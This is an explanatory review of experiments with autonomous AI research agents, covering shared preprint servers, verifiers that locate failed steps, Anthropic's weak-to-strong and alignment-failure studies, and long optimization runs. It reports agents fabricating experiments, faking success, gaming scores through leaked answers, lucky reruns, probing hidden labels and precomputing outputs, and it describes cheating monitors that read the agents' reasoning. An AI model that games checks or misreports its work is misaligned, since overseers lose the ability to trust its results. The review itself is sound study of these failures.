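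These models date from early 2026. In a more recent test, Lee, Kim and colleagues gave nine agents open scientific problems (*Into the Unknown*, 2026). According to Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), 114 of the agents' 135 papers failed an integrity check, and several agents described experiments that had never taken place. GPT-6 Astra did best, but even it produced no paper that met all the experts' requirements.

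### Twelve weeks on a shared preprint server

ResearchArena's agents worked alone and were reviewed only at the end. In a much larger experiment, agents could read, criticise and build on each other's work for twelve weeks. Ahmad, Schmidgall, Buehler and colleagues published the results in November 2026 as *A Society of AI Scientists*, and Maier (2026) describes them in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

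The experiment grew from one laboratory to five and finally to 35. About two-thirds of its 936 agents ran on Claude models. The agents produced 936 studies with code and data, posted them to a shared server, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves. Most studies trained or examined language models small enough for other agents to rerun the experiments.

The human operators provided the hardware and budgets and chose the research topics. The rules prohibited them from writing code, debugging or editing papers. So people still made the first of the four decisions, at least in outline, while the agents chose the methods, checked the results and decided when to stop.

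In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours. The incentives may have helped, because negative results earned the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6 percent of the studies found support for their main hypothesis.

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with an agent as its editor. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, about four cents each. Its referees normally saw only the text of a submission. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one." A referee who objects to nearly as many sound papers as unsound ones provides little information, even if each objection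 looks sensible.

Reading the code worked much better. When the referees ran out of credits, the editor opened the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

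A guest editor then turned each of 276 referee criticisms into a script and ran it on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees had some sense of which problems were serious, but only running the scripts could show which ones overturned the conclusion.

Adding referees does not solve this if they share the same blind spots, as many of these agents did because they ran on the same family of models. Torres (2026) describes a similar case in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track. In a protein design competition, a separate reviewing agent helped but could miss errors because it shared the other agents' assumptions. Torres also describes MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server that draws its review panels from different model families where possible.

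### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A paper and its code still leave out most of what an agent did. The full log of a run shows more, but it can have up to 200 steps, and a reviewer has to find the step that mattered.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 logs of agents repairing software, working in a computer terminal and analysing biological data. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong given what the agent knew at that point, and led away from a solution. Agreement between annotators on the exact step was good, at 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

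In the software and terminal runs, all the other steps had labels too, which showed how errors spread. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software repair and 5.3 percent in the terminal. After a wrong step, these figures rose to 40.4 and 58.1 percent. In about 84 percent of the failed runs, the last step looked correct, so a reviewer who read only the end would have found no error.

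Noticing a mistake did not help the agents much either. In software repair, agents solved the task 76 percent of the time whether or not they had noticed their first mistake. In terminal tasks, they succeeded 18 percent of the time if they had noticed it and 16 percent if they had not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the large difference between the two kinds of task to feedback, because a failing software test catches an error that the agent's own reasoning has missed.

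They then asked six leading models to find the first mistake in 1,423 of the logs. The best model found the exact step in 26.8 percent of the failed software runs and 32.3 percent of the failed terminal runs. The best result for the biology runs, which were much shorter, was 63.2 percent. The models often came close. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9 percent of failed software runs but came within three steps of it in 48.7 percent.

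Judging only whether a run contained a mistake looks easier at first. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged runs that really had failed) with recall R (the share of failed runs that the model flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-5.5 had the best score on software repair, 0.70. But 51 percent of those runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would have a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.68. On terminal tasks, where three-quarters of the runs had failed, flagging every run would score 0.86, and the best model scored 0.88. The models clearly beat this baseline only on the short biology runs, scoring 0.80 against 0.54. On software repair, GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the failures but raised many false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures.

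Training on the human labels worked better than using a larger model. Rahman and colleagues built Scout, a verifier with only 4 billion parameters, and trained it to label each step as correct or incorrect. Designing its reward took some care. Suppose the reward were the average of two rates, the share of correct steps that Scout accepts (R_c) and the share of incorrect steps that it catches (R_i). It could then earn 0.5 by calling everything correct, without finding any mistakes. For failed runs, they multiplied the two rates instead:

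reward = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · v

Here v is 1 if Scout's verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise, so Scout now gets no credit for calling every step of a failed run correct.

Scout located mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. It also helped choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench, picking the attempt that Scout rated highest raised success from 81.8 to 90.2 percent, while picking with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 84.3 percent. The gain from Scout was smaller on SWE-bench Verified (75.6 to 78.0 percent) and on the biology tasks (50.1 to 53.2 percent), which Scout had never seen in training. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the largest gain comes from seven or eight of them. Still, a verifier that is cheap to run and improves the results of a much stronger agent is an advance for unattended work.

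In all three domains, however, someone had defined success before the run began. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked success, for example by writing placeholder solutions or simulating a finished run. This happened most often in open-ended, science-style tasks that had no automatic check.

### Correct numbers and findings that matter

Checking a reported number is comparatively easy because the answer is already in the files. A reviewer reruns the code, compares the result with the reported value, and should reach the same verdict as any other competent reviewer. The society's agents did this well. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, and agents who recomputed a sample of headline findings from those files reproduced every one.

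It is harder to judge whether a number supports the claim based on it. Maier reports that 552 of the society's abstracts described null results, and that 68 percent of these treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy by 2 points, with a standard error of 3. The 95 percent confidence interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 3, or roughly −4 to +8. The result is consistent with no effect and with a large improvement. Rerunning the code would reproduce both the 2 and the 3, so it would not expose the error of concluding that the method has no effect. Likewise, rerunning the fertiliser script would confirm both average heights but reveal nothing about the dead seedlings.

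Whether a finding matters depends on things outside the files, such as what other researchers already know, which problems are holding them up, and what they will do with the result. Even checking whether somebody has already done the work requires a literature search. One ResearchArena paper on data cleaning closely resembled an existing method called ShapleyPipe, but did not cite it or compare against it. Scout could learn to find mistakes because people largely agreed on where they were. Nobody has comparable labels for importance, and human reviewers often disagree about which papers deserve acceptance.

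Ahmad and colleagues tried to measure novelty in two ways. First, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matching human preprints with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for careful claims, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans. But according to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The ratings came from models that read only the text. In a separate test, all 21 text-only judges the team tried failed a basic check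 with scrambled text, so small differences in novelty scores deserve little weight.

The second comparison looked for specific contributions rather than relying on general impressions of quality. It covered the agents' 125 main studies of continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) and 166 human papers on the subject from leading conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies. Seventy-six percent of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11 percent of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves.

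This comparison favours the humans, because conferences had selected their papers partly for novelty, while nobody had selected the agents' studies this way. Equal credit for negative results may also have given the agents less reason to look for solutions. Neither point seems large enough to explain the whole gap. Working as a community also did not obviously help the agents explore. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader.

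These results fit the proposal in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) that software handle the objective checks while human reviewers concentrate on significance, novelty and taste. A scientist quoted in Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* found the AI-written papers she saw at the conference technically correct but "neither interesting nor important." One exception began when Silvia Terragni, an engineer at the freelancing company Upwork, told ChatGPT about the kinds of problems her company deals with and asked it for paper ideas. One of those ideas became one of the conference's top three papers.

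## Nine Claude agents on one scored problem in AI safety

If people choose a worthwhile problem in advance and attach a score to it, nobody has to judge afterwards whether the findings matter. Researchers at Anthropic tried this with a problem from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports that nine Claude agents worked on the problem for five days and far outscored two human researchers. Wen and colleagues also questioned whether agents need research taste at all.

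### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

People can train today's models by rating their answers, because they can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. That may stop working once a model writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem ahead of time by putting a small language model in the human supervisor's place.

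They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels alone. The larger model could learn to copy the mistakes, but it has already learned a lot about the task from its general training, so the labels may only need to bring out that knowledge. They also separately trained the larger model on correct labels to get a ceiling for comparison.

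The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far a method gets from the weak model's level to that ceiling:

PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

Suppose the small model is right 60 percent of the time, and the large one reaches 80 percent with correct labels. A method that gets the large model to 64.6 percent using only the weak labels has a PGR of 4.6 / 20 = 0.23. One that gets it to 79.4 percent has a PGR of 19.4 / 20 = 0.97. If the large model ends up below 60 percent, the PGR is negative. With a gap of 20 points, each point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05, so small random errors in accuracy become five times as large in the PGR.

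When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. Results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and developers use such predictions to train their models.

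Wen and colleagues chose this preference task for their agents. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could test many ideas. How to supervise a stronger model is an open question, but the agents' work on this task could be scored against correct labels that they had no access to.

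### 800 agent-hours

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contained code for training models and for several earlier methods. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, upload code to a shared store, and send predictions to a scoring service that returned the PGR. The team suggested to each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as looking at the model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. It prescribed no workflow beyond that, so the agents chose their own experiments and decided when to drop an idea.

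Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours over five days, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' 800. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. But a laboratory can buy 800 agent-hours far more easily than it can hire a researcher for the equivalent 100 working days.

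One of the simpler methods the agents found, called MDL Curriculum, scored 0.68. It works like this:

1. The weak teacher labels every training example and gives its confidence in each label.
2. The student trains on the half with the most confident labels, going through them twice.
3. The same student then goes through all the examples three times, with the learning rate halved so that each example changes it less.

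Suppose the teacher is right on 70 percent of the confident half and 50 percent of the rest. With two possible answers, the labels in the less confident half are no better than random guesses. The student first learns a pattern from the better labels, and the smaller steps afterwards make it harder for the noise to overwrite that pattern.

The methods with higher scores also drew on what the student had already learned. One that scored 0.93 used the fact that the order of the two replies should not matter. If the student gives the first reply an 80 percent chance of being better, it should give that reply the same chance when it comes second. The method adjusted the student towards predictions that were confident and consistent in this way, and combined 16 trained copies. Wen and colleagues found most of the ideas simple and intuitive, and checking them took far less time than coming up with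 them would have.

### Starting directions, workflows and shared findings

To test whether the starting directions helped, the team ran a second group of nine agents without them. These agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score than the first group, but still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

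Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the ideas into eleven families, and measured their diversity with the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits, three groups of three give 1.58, and nine agents in the same family give 0. The entropy collapsed quickly in the group without directions and stayed higher in the group with them. Each condition had only one group of agents, so some of the difference between the two groups' scores may be due to chance.

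The convergence is well documented. In *ResearchGym* (2026), more than 20 agent runs on continual learning all produced variants of a single recipe under different names. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that running ten agents in parallel did not prevent convergence, because identical prompts led to similar proposals. Switching models may not help much either. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that ideas from different models and scaffolds often overlapped, and that AI-generated ideas covered 7.5 percent less ground than human papers in the same research areas.

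The team's other design lessons come only from development logs. Wen and colleagues saw these patterns in many development runs but did not test them at full scale:

- **Fixed workflows did worse than none.** A fixed order of planning, coding, a quick test and full training forced agents into expensive runs even when an idea rested on an untested assumption. Agents without a workflow tested the assumption cheaply first.
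- **Vague directions did better than specific ideas.** When Claude generated a large pool of detailed ideas in advance, they clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded principled did not work.
- **Local access to shared findings did best.** The team tried a keyword search, a search service run by another agent, and copying all the findings into every sandbox. With local copies, agents came across useful results they would not have known to search for.

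The first lesson is a reason to doubt fixed pipelines such as the AI Scientist's, but without published scores it is hard to tell how much a fixed workflow lowers performance.

### Transfer and gaming the score

The team applied the two best methods from the preference task to two new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems and computer programs were correct, and allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. That method relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

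A test with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system was less successful. The method improved the prediction of helpful replies by only 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that scored 0.78. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it using the strong model's own preference between the replies. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to be useful. Wen and colleagues, who tried only this method, suspect that they asked the model for its preferences too crudely.

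The agents also gamed the score in ways that no one on the team had predicted. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data that revealed the right answers, some selected lucky runs, and some used the scoring service to recover part of the hidden labels. The team disqualified the entries it caught and tried to fix the loopholes, but the agents found new ones. Mathematics and code were especially easy to game, so the team kept them out of the main search and used them only to test transfer.

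Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. The agents in the main experiment had no limit, so 0.97 is the best of many scores on the same test set, and some of it is probably luck. The 0.94 on mathematics is stronger evidence that the best method works, because the agents had not searched for methods on that task.

### Ten alignment failures

The August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested a broader set of problems with stricter safeguards. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models.

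For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then searched for methods in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the shared results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any score for it. A separate model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes and submitted it to an evaluator. The routine was more prescribed than in April, so some fixed steps evidently don't prevent good results.

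Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.47, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.34. If a method fails to improve on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent cannot succeed by concentrating on a single benchmark.

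| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicting its own belief under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
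| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all the automated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

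However, the methods lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but the samples were so small that a method could lower scores by up to 11 to 13 points and still pass.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether one compares averages or best methods. On deception, the agents' runs closed 85 percent of the gap on average and the human ideas 20 percent, but according to Anthropic, the best agent method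 was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This result is far more encouraging than April's production test. However, the 65 percent comes from the same kind of automated audit the agent had been optimizing against, and it covers only the ten failures.

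A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, and none of the 39 became a reported method. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated their intentions. Chen and colleagues warn that a future agent might try harder to hide its intentions.

### Can diversity replace research taste?

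Wen and colleagues argue that agents that try enough different directions may not need taste, if taste just means picking the ones that turn out to work. An elegant idea can lose to a plain one, and cheap experiments will show which is better. Anthropic similarly suggests that generating many ideas could make up for poor taste.

The arithmetic partly supports this. If each idea has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 percent and 150 ideas, that chance is 78 percent. A researcher with better taste, whose ideas work 2 percent of the time, would have a 95 percent chance with 150 ideas, but so would an agent that tried 300 ideas at 1 percent. If the 150 attempts are only 30 distinct ideas tried five times each, the chance falls to 26 percent. The argument therefore holds only if the ideas differ and there is a reliable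 way to tell which ones work without much time or compute.

The evidence that diversity improves results is mixed. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites earlier work in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. In *FML-bench* (2025), scaffolds that explored more widely tended to do better with the same model, but when the scaffold stayed the same and the model changed, diversity did not decide which model did better.

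*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when one agent repeats a task. On one programming problem, eight runs levelled off at scores from 68 to 100, each mostly refining the kind of solution it had found early on. Across 13 tasks, variety helped much more when later attempts could build on the best earlier one. Splitting the budget among four separate runs and keeping the best raised the average normalized score only from 0.47 to 0.54, while periodically starting four new attempts from the best work so far, with an empty conversation history, raised it to 0.78.

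The August follow-up tested April's main design lesson more directly and did not confirm it. For the jailbreak problem, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents started from the same human idea, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error. Different starting ideas made the early search broader (1.9 bits of entropy, against 1.5 for a shared idea), but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. Later, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, which means almost every method came from one family.

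Broader exploration also didn't go with higher scores across the ten failures. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods used the same published technique. One likely reason for the difference from April is that these problems already had good solutions in the literature, and all the agents read the same survey. Agents lose little by converging on a method that works. On a less settled problem, the first approach that looks promising may be poor, so different starting points should help more. April's result might also have been luck, since there was only one team per condition.

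Forcing the agents to be more original had mixed effects. In two further runs, a model rejected any proposal it did not find surprising enough. Their scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In the conversation audits, their method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but their method for sycophancy was worse.

Given a good score, a large number of attempts seems able to replace much of the taste needed to choose a method, but not the taste needed to build the score. When Chen and colleagues had a team work on a single prompt injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but 2 percent and −12 percent on two unseen ones, so it had learned the benchmark without fixing the behaviour. In the main study, people had chosen the benchmarks and checked samples from each by hand, just as people had chosen the problem, the models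 and the starting directions in April. Wen and colleagues accept this and expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations.

The argument from diversity is much weaker for open-ended tasks. Agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, as many did in the society of 936. Without a score, no experiment will identify the one agent that avoids a common mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that optimizing for human approval leaves the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch.

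## Thirty-six optimization tasks: where long runs lose ground

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) reduces research on a scored task to three short files. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted an agent to improve the training of a small language model overnight on one graphics processor. One file prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must not touch it. Another holds the model and its training code, where the agent may change anything. The last contains plain-English instructions for the agent, and it is the only file the person edits. The agent then repeats one cycle:

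```
repeat until someone stops the run:
    change the training code
    train for five minutes
    if the score improved:  keep the change
    else:                   discard it
```

The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p(token) / number of bytes

A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits to encode it. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

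The fixed five-minute limit makes any two experiments comparable, but it also favours changes that improve results quickly. The loop throws away a change that would have helped only in combination with another. After a hundred comparisons on the same text, some of the changes it kept will have scored better only by luck.

### 756 runs

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) examined what happens when agents run such loops for hours on many kinds of problem. The evaluation covered seven models and 36 tasks, with three runs for each pairing, or 756 in all. Most of the team works at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, whose own model, LongCat-2.0, was one of the seven. All the models ran in Claude Code, and the runs cost about $100,000 in total.

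The tasks came from Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLab*. Fifteen ask the agent to speed up ordinary software such as sorting or encryption, ten are algorithmic puzzles, seven involve training or serving AI models, and four require fast code for graphics processors (GPUs). Each task comes with a working but slow or crude starting program, a time budget of 2 to 12 hours, and a hidden solution by a human expert. A verifier places the agent's result on a scale from 0 to 1. For speed tasks the formula is

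score = ½ · log(m_start / m) / log(m_start / m_expert)

where m is the running time. In one task, the starting program took 750 milliseconds and the expert's 100. Matching the expert earns 0.5. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 got the time down to 18 milliseconds after 44 rounds of measuring and editing, which works out at about 0.93. On tasks where quality has a natural ceiling, such as accuracy, the scale is linear and matching the expert earns 1.0. An average over all 36 tasks therefore can't be read as a percentage of expert performance.

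### Typical runs and best runs

Li and colleagues report the average of the three runs and the best of the three, each averaged over the tasks. Suppose one model scores 0.7 on all three runs and another scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Both have a best score of 0.7, but their averages are 0.7 and 0.4.

| Model | Average of three | Best of three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.051 |
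| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.109 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.142 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 0.102 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 0.166 |

Opus leads DeepSeek by 0.237 on average scores. The lead shrinks to 0.122 when only the best of three runs counts, because dropping the two worse runs raises DeepSeek's score much more than Opus's. On 19 tasks where every model had room to improve, 13 of DeepSeek's 57 runs scored zero. So the weaker models can often find a good solution, but they can't be relied on to find it in any one run.

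Taking the best of three runs favors erratic models, because a wider spread of scores produces a higher maximum even if the average stays the same. It is still a fair measure when a verifier can pick the best run. Three GPT-5.5 runs cost about $50 per task, and the best of them averaged 0.772, while a single Opus run cost about $90 and averaged 0.739. Without a verifier, nobody would know which run to keep, so the average across runs is the better guide.

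The gap was widest on GPU code, where the average score ranged from 0.214 for DeepSeek to 0.617 for Opus. On the puzzles, all seven models had best scores between 0.85 and 0.93.

### Solution framing, execution and feedback control

To find out where runs went wrong, Li and colleagues had the agents save a version of their program after every round. The researchers computed three measures from each version's verifier score and the run's logs, without using a model as a judge.

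Solution framing captures how soon an agent finds a good direction. Let hᵢ be the best score among the first i versions. The measure averages it over an early, a middle and a late stage:

framing = ⅓ · (mean of h₁…h₅ + mean of h₆…h₁₀ + mean of h₁₁…h₂₀)

If a run ends before version 20, its best score carries forward. A run that reaches 0.6 with its first version scores 0.6 overall, while one that starts from zero and reaches 0.6 only at version 11 scores 0.2. The name slightly overstates what the score measures, because a good idea badly programmed looks the same as a bad idea.

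Execution is the share of later versions that run and give correct output, reduced for failed builds. A working version counts as 1 if no builds failed, 0.85 after one failed build, 0.70 after two, and 0.50 after four or more. A version that does not work counts as 0.

If the score never fell between versions, feedback control is the final score divided by the highest score of the run. If it did fall, feedback control is the average of that ratio and a recovery term. The recovery term is the share of each loss that the agent recovered, divided by the number of versions this took and reduced further for extra attempts in between. An agent that drops from 0.6 to 0.4, returns to 0.6 two versions later and finishes there gets at most (1 + ½) / 2 = 0.75, while an agent that stays at 0.6 throughout gets 1.

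GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with similar scores after behaving very differently:

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Versions scored per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Share of its best score reached by the first version | 45% | 84% |
| Rounds with a failed build | 0.8% | 17.6% |
| Share of steps at which the score fell | 13.4% | 6.9% |
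| Credit for recovering from a fall | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Gemini made most of its eventual progress in its first version and stopped soon afterwards, while GPT-5.5 began lower and improved step by step. Gemini scored higher on feedback control, the headline measure, mainly because it took few steps and so its score had few chances to fall. When its score did fall, Gemini recovered less of the loss than GPT-5.5 did, or recovered it more slowly (last row). Li and colleagues acknowledge that taking few steps can raise this measure, which also helps explain why LongCat-2.0, sixth of seven on average score, came first on feedback control with 0.928.

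Both models also left much of their time unused. The sample task instructions tell the agent to use its full budget, which was at least two hours, but Gemini averaged 66 minutes per task and GPT-5.5 averaged 70. Xu and colleagues found the same in earlier models. In their tests, persistence in measuring and editing predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt did.

The kind of task mattered as much as the model. GPU code had the lowest scores of the four task categories for framing (0.370) and execution (0.850), but a high score for feedback control (0.924). Agents struggled to find a faster program and get it working, but rarely lost one once they had it. Model development had the highest execution score (0.985) and the lowest feedback control score (0.743). Almost any change to a training script will run, but it is hard to tell whether the change helped.

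One DeepSeek run shows how that goes wrong. The agent had to choose up to 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000 to make a small model follow instructions better. On a quick test of 50 prompts, an early selection scored 0.52, compared with 0.48 for the model before training, and the agent spent six rounds trying to match or beat that result. With only 50 prompts, the standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52 / 50), or about 0.07, so a difference of 0.04 could easily be noise. The full test of 541 prompts, with a standard error of 0.02, showed that every selection had made the model worse. The agent ended up choosing just eight examples, enough for a single training step, which left the model about as good as before. The agent had diagnosed the problem correctly, but the verifier gave it 0.93, nearly full marks, for a training set that didn't improve the model.

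### Lessons from earlier attempts

Li and colleagues tested whether the experience an agent builds up over hours of work helps it. In one experiment, they stopped runs near the midpoint and continued each run twice, once with the agent that had its history and once with a fresh agent that got the same program but no history, notes or code comments. They compared the next version each agent saved.

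Experience raised the next version's score for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 (Opus) and 0.145 (LongCat). Kimi's average fell by 0.013, though experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. On a sorting task, GPT-5.5 had already found that one method was slow, but without its history it went straight back to that method. History can also preserve wrong conclusions. On a GPU task, DeepSeek had tried a stronger algorithm once, measured it as slow and dropped it. The agent that kept this history stayed with the weaker algorithm, while the one without it tried the stronger algorithm again, got it right and overtook the first agent. Comparing only the next version probably understates the value of forgetting, since a fresh agent has to learn the program first.

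The other experiment tested whether lessons from one task helped on others. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on a source task, then used it in three new runs on each of several other tasks in the same category, 19 in all. The average rose by 0.093 for DeepSeek, 0.063 for GPT-5.5 and 0.040 for GLM. It hardly changed for Opus (+0.001) and fell by 0.017 for Gemini and 0.021 for LongCat.

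DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about checking constraints, verifying results and going back to the last good version. With them, none of its 57 runs scored zero. Lessons from the data selection task, such as finding out how noisy a test is before trusting it, raised DeepSeek's average by 0.26 on the unrelated task of serving a language model faster. Specific tricks transferred badly. For example, Opus spent six rounds storing results for reuse in a task where the inputs rarely repeated.

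Gemini learned a worse lesson, which it called "semantic mocking". Asked to speed up SHA-256, a standard function that computes a digital fingerprint of a file, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Its best score on that task rose by 0.62, although the function was no faster. Across all 19 tasks, Gemini's best score was almost unchanged on average (+0.003), but without this false gain it would have fallen by about 0.03.

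The smaller differences may be noise, because each task had only three runs. The comparison is also slightly biased in favour of the lessons. Li and colleagues left out tasks on which any model had averaged 0.95 or more, then used those same earlier runs as the baseline. Tasks on which the models had been unlucky were therefore more likely to stay in, and scores on these would tend to rise in new runs even without the lessons. This bias can't easily explain why DeepSeek's zeros disappeared.

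Access to the complete files of the earlier run lowered the average of three models by 0.007, while lessons they had written themselves raised it by 0.035. In both pairings tested, models did worse with another model's lessons than with their own. GLM lost its whole gain when it used LongCat's lessons, and GLM's lessons did not help LongCat.

### Changing the scaffold

Li and colleagues reran all 36 tasks with three of the models in a different scaffold, OpenCode, and also ran GPT-5.5 and Kimi in their own developers' scaffolds. Kimi's average score rose by 0.055 in its developer's scaffold and by 0.046 in OpenCode, while GPT-5.5's rose by 0.019 and 0.014, respectively. Best scores moved by at most 0.035, and the three models' ranking never changed. Li and colleagues conclude that a scaffold mainly affects how consistently a model performs, not how well it can do at its best.

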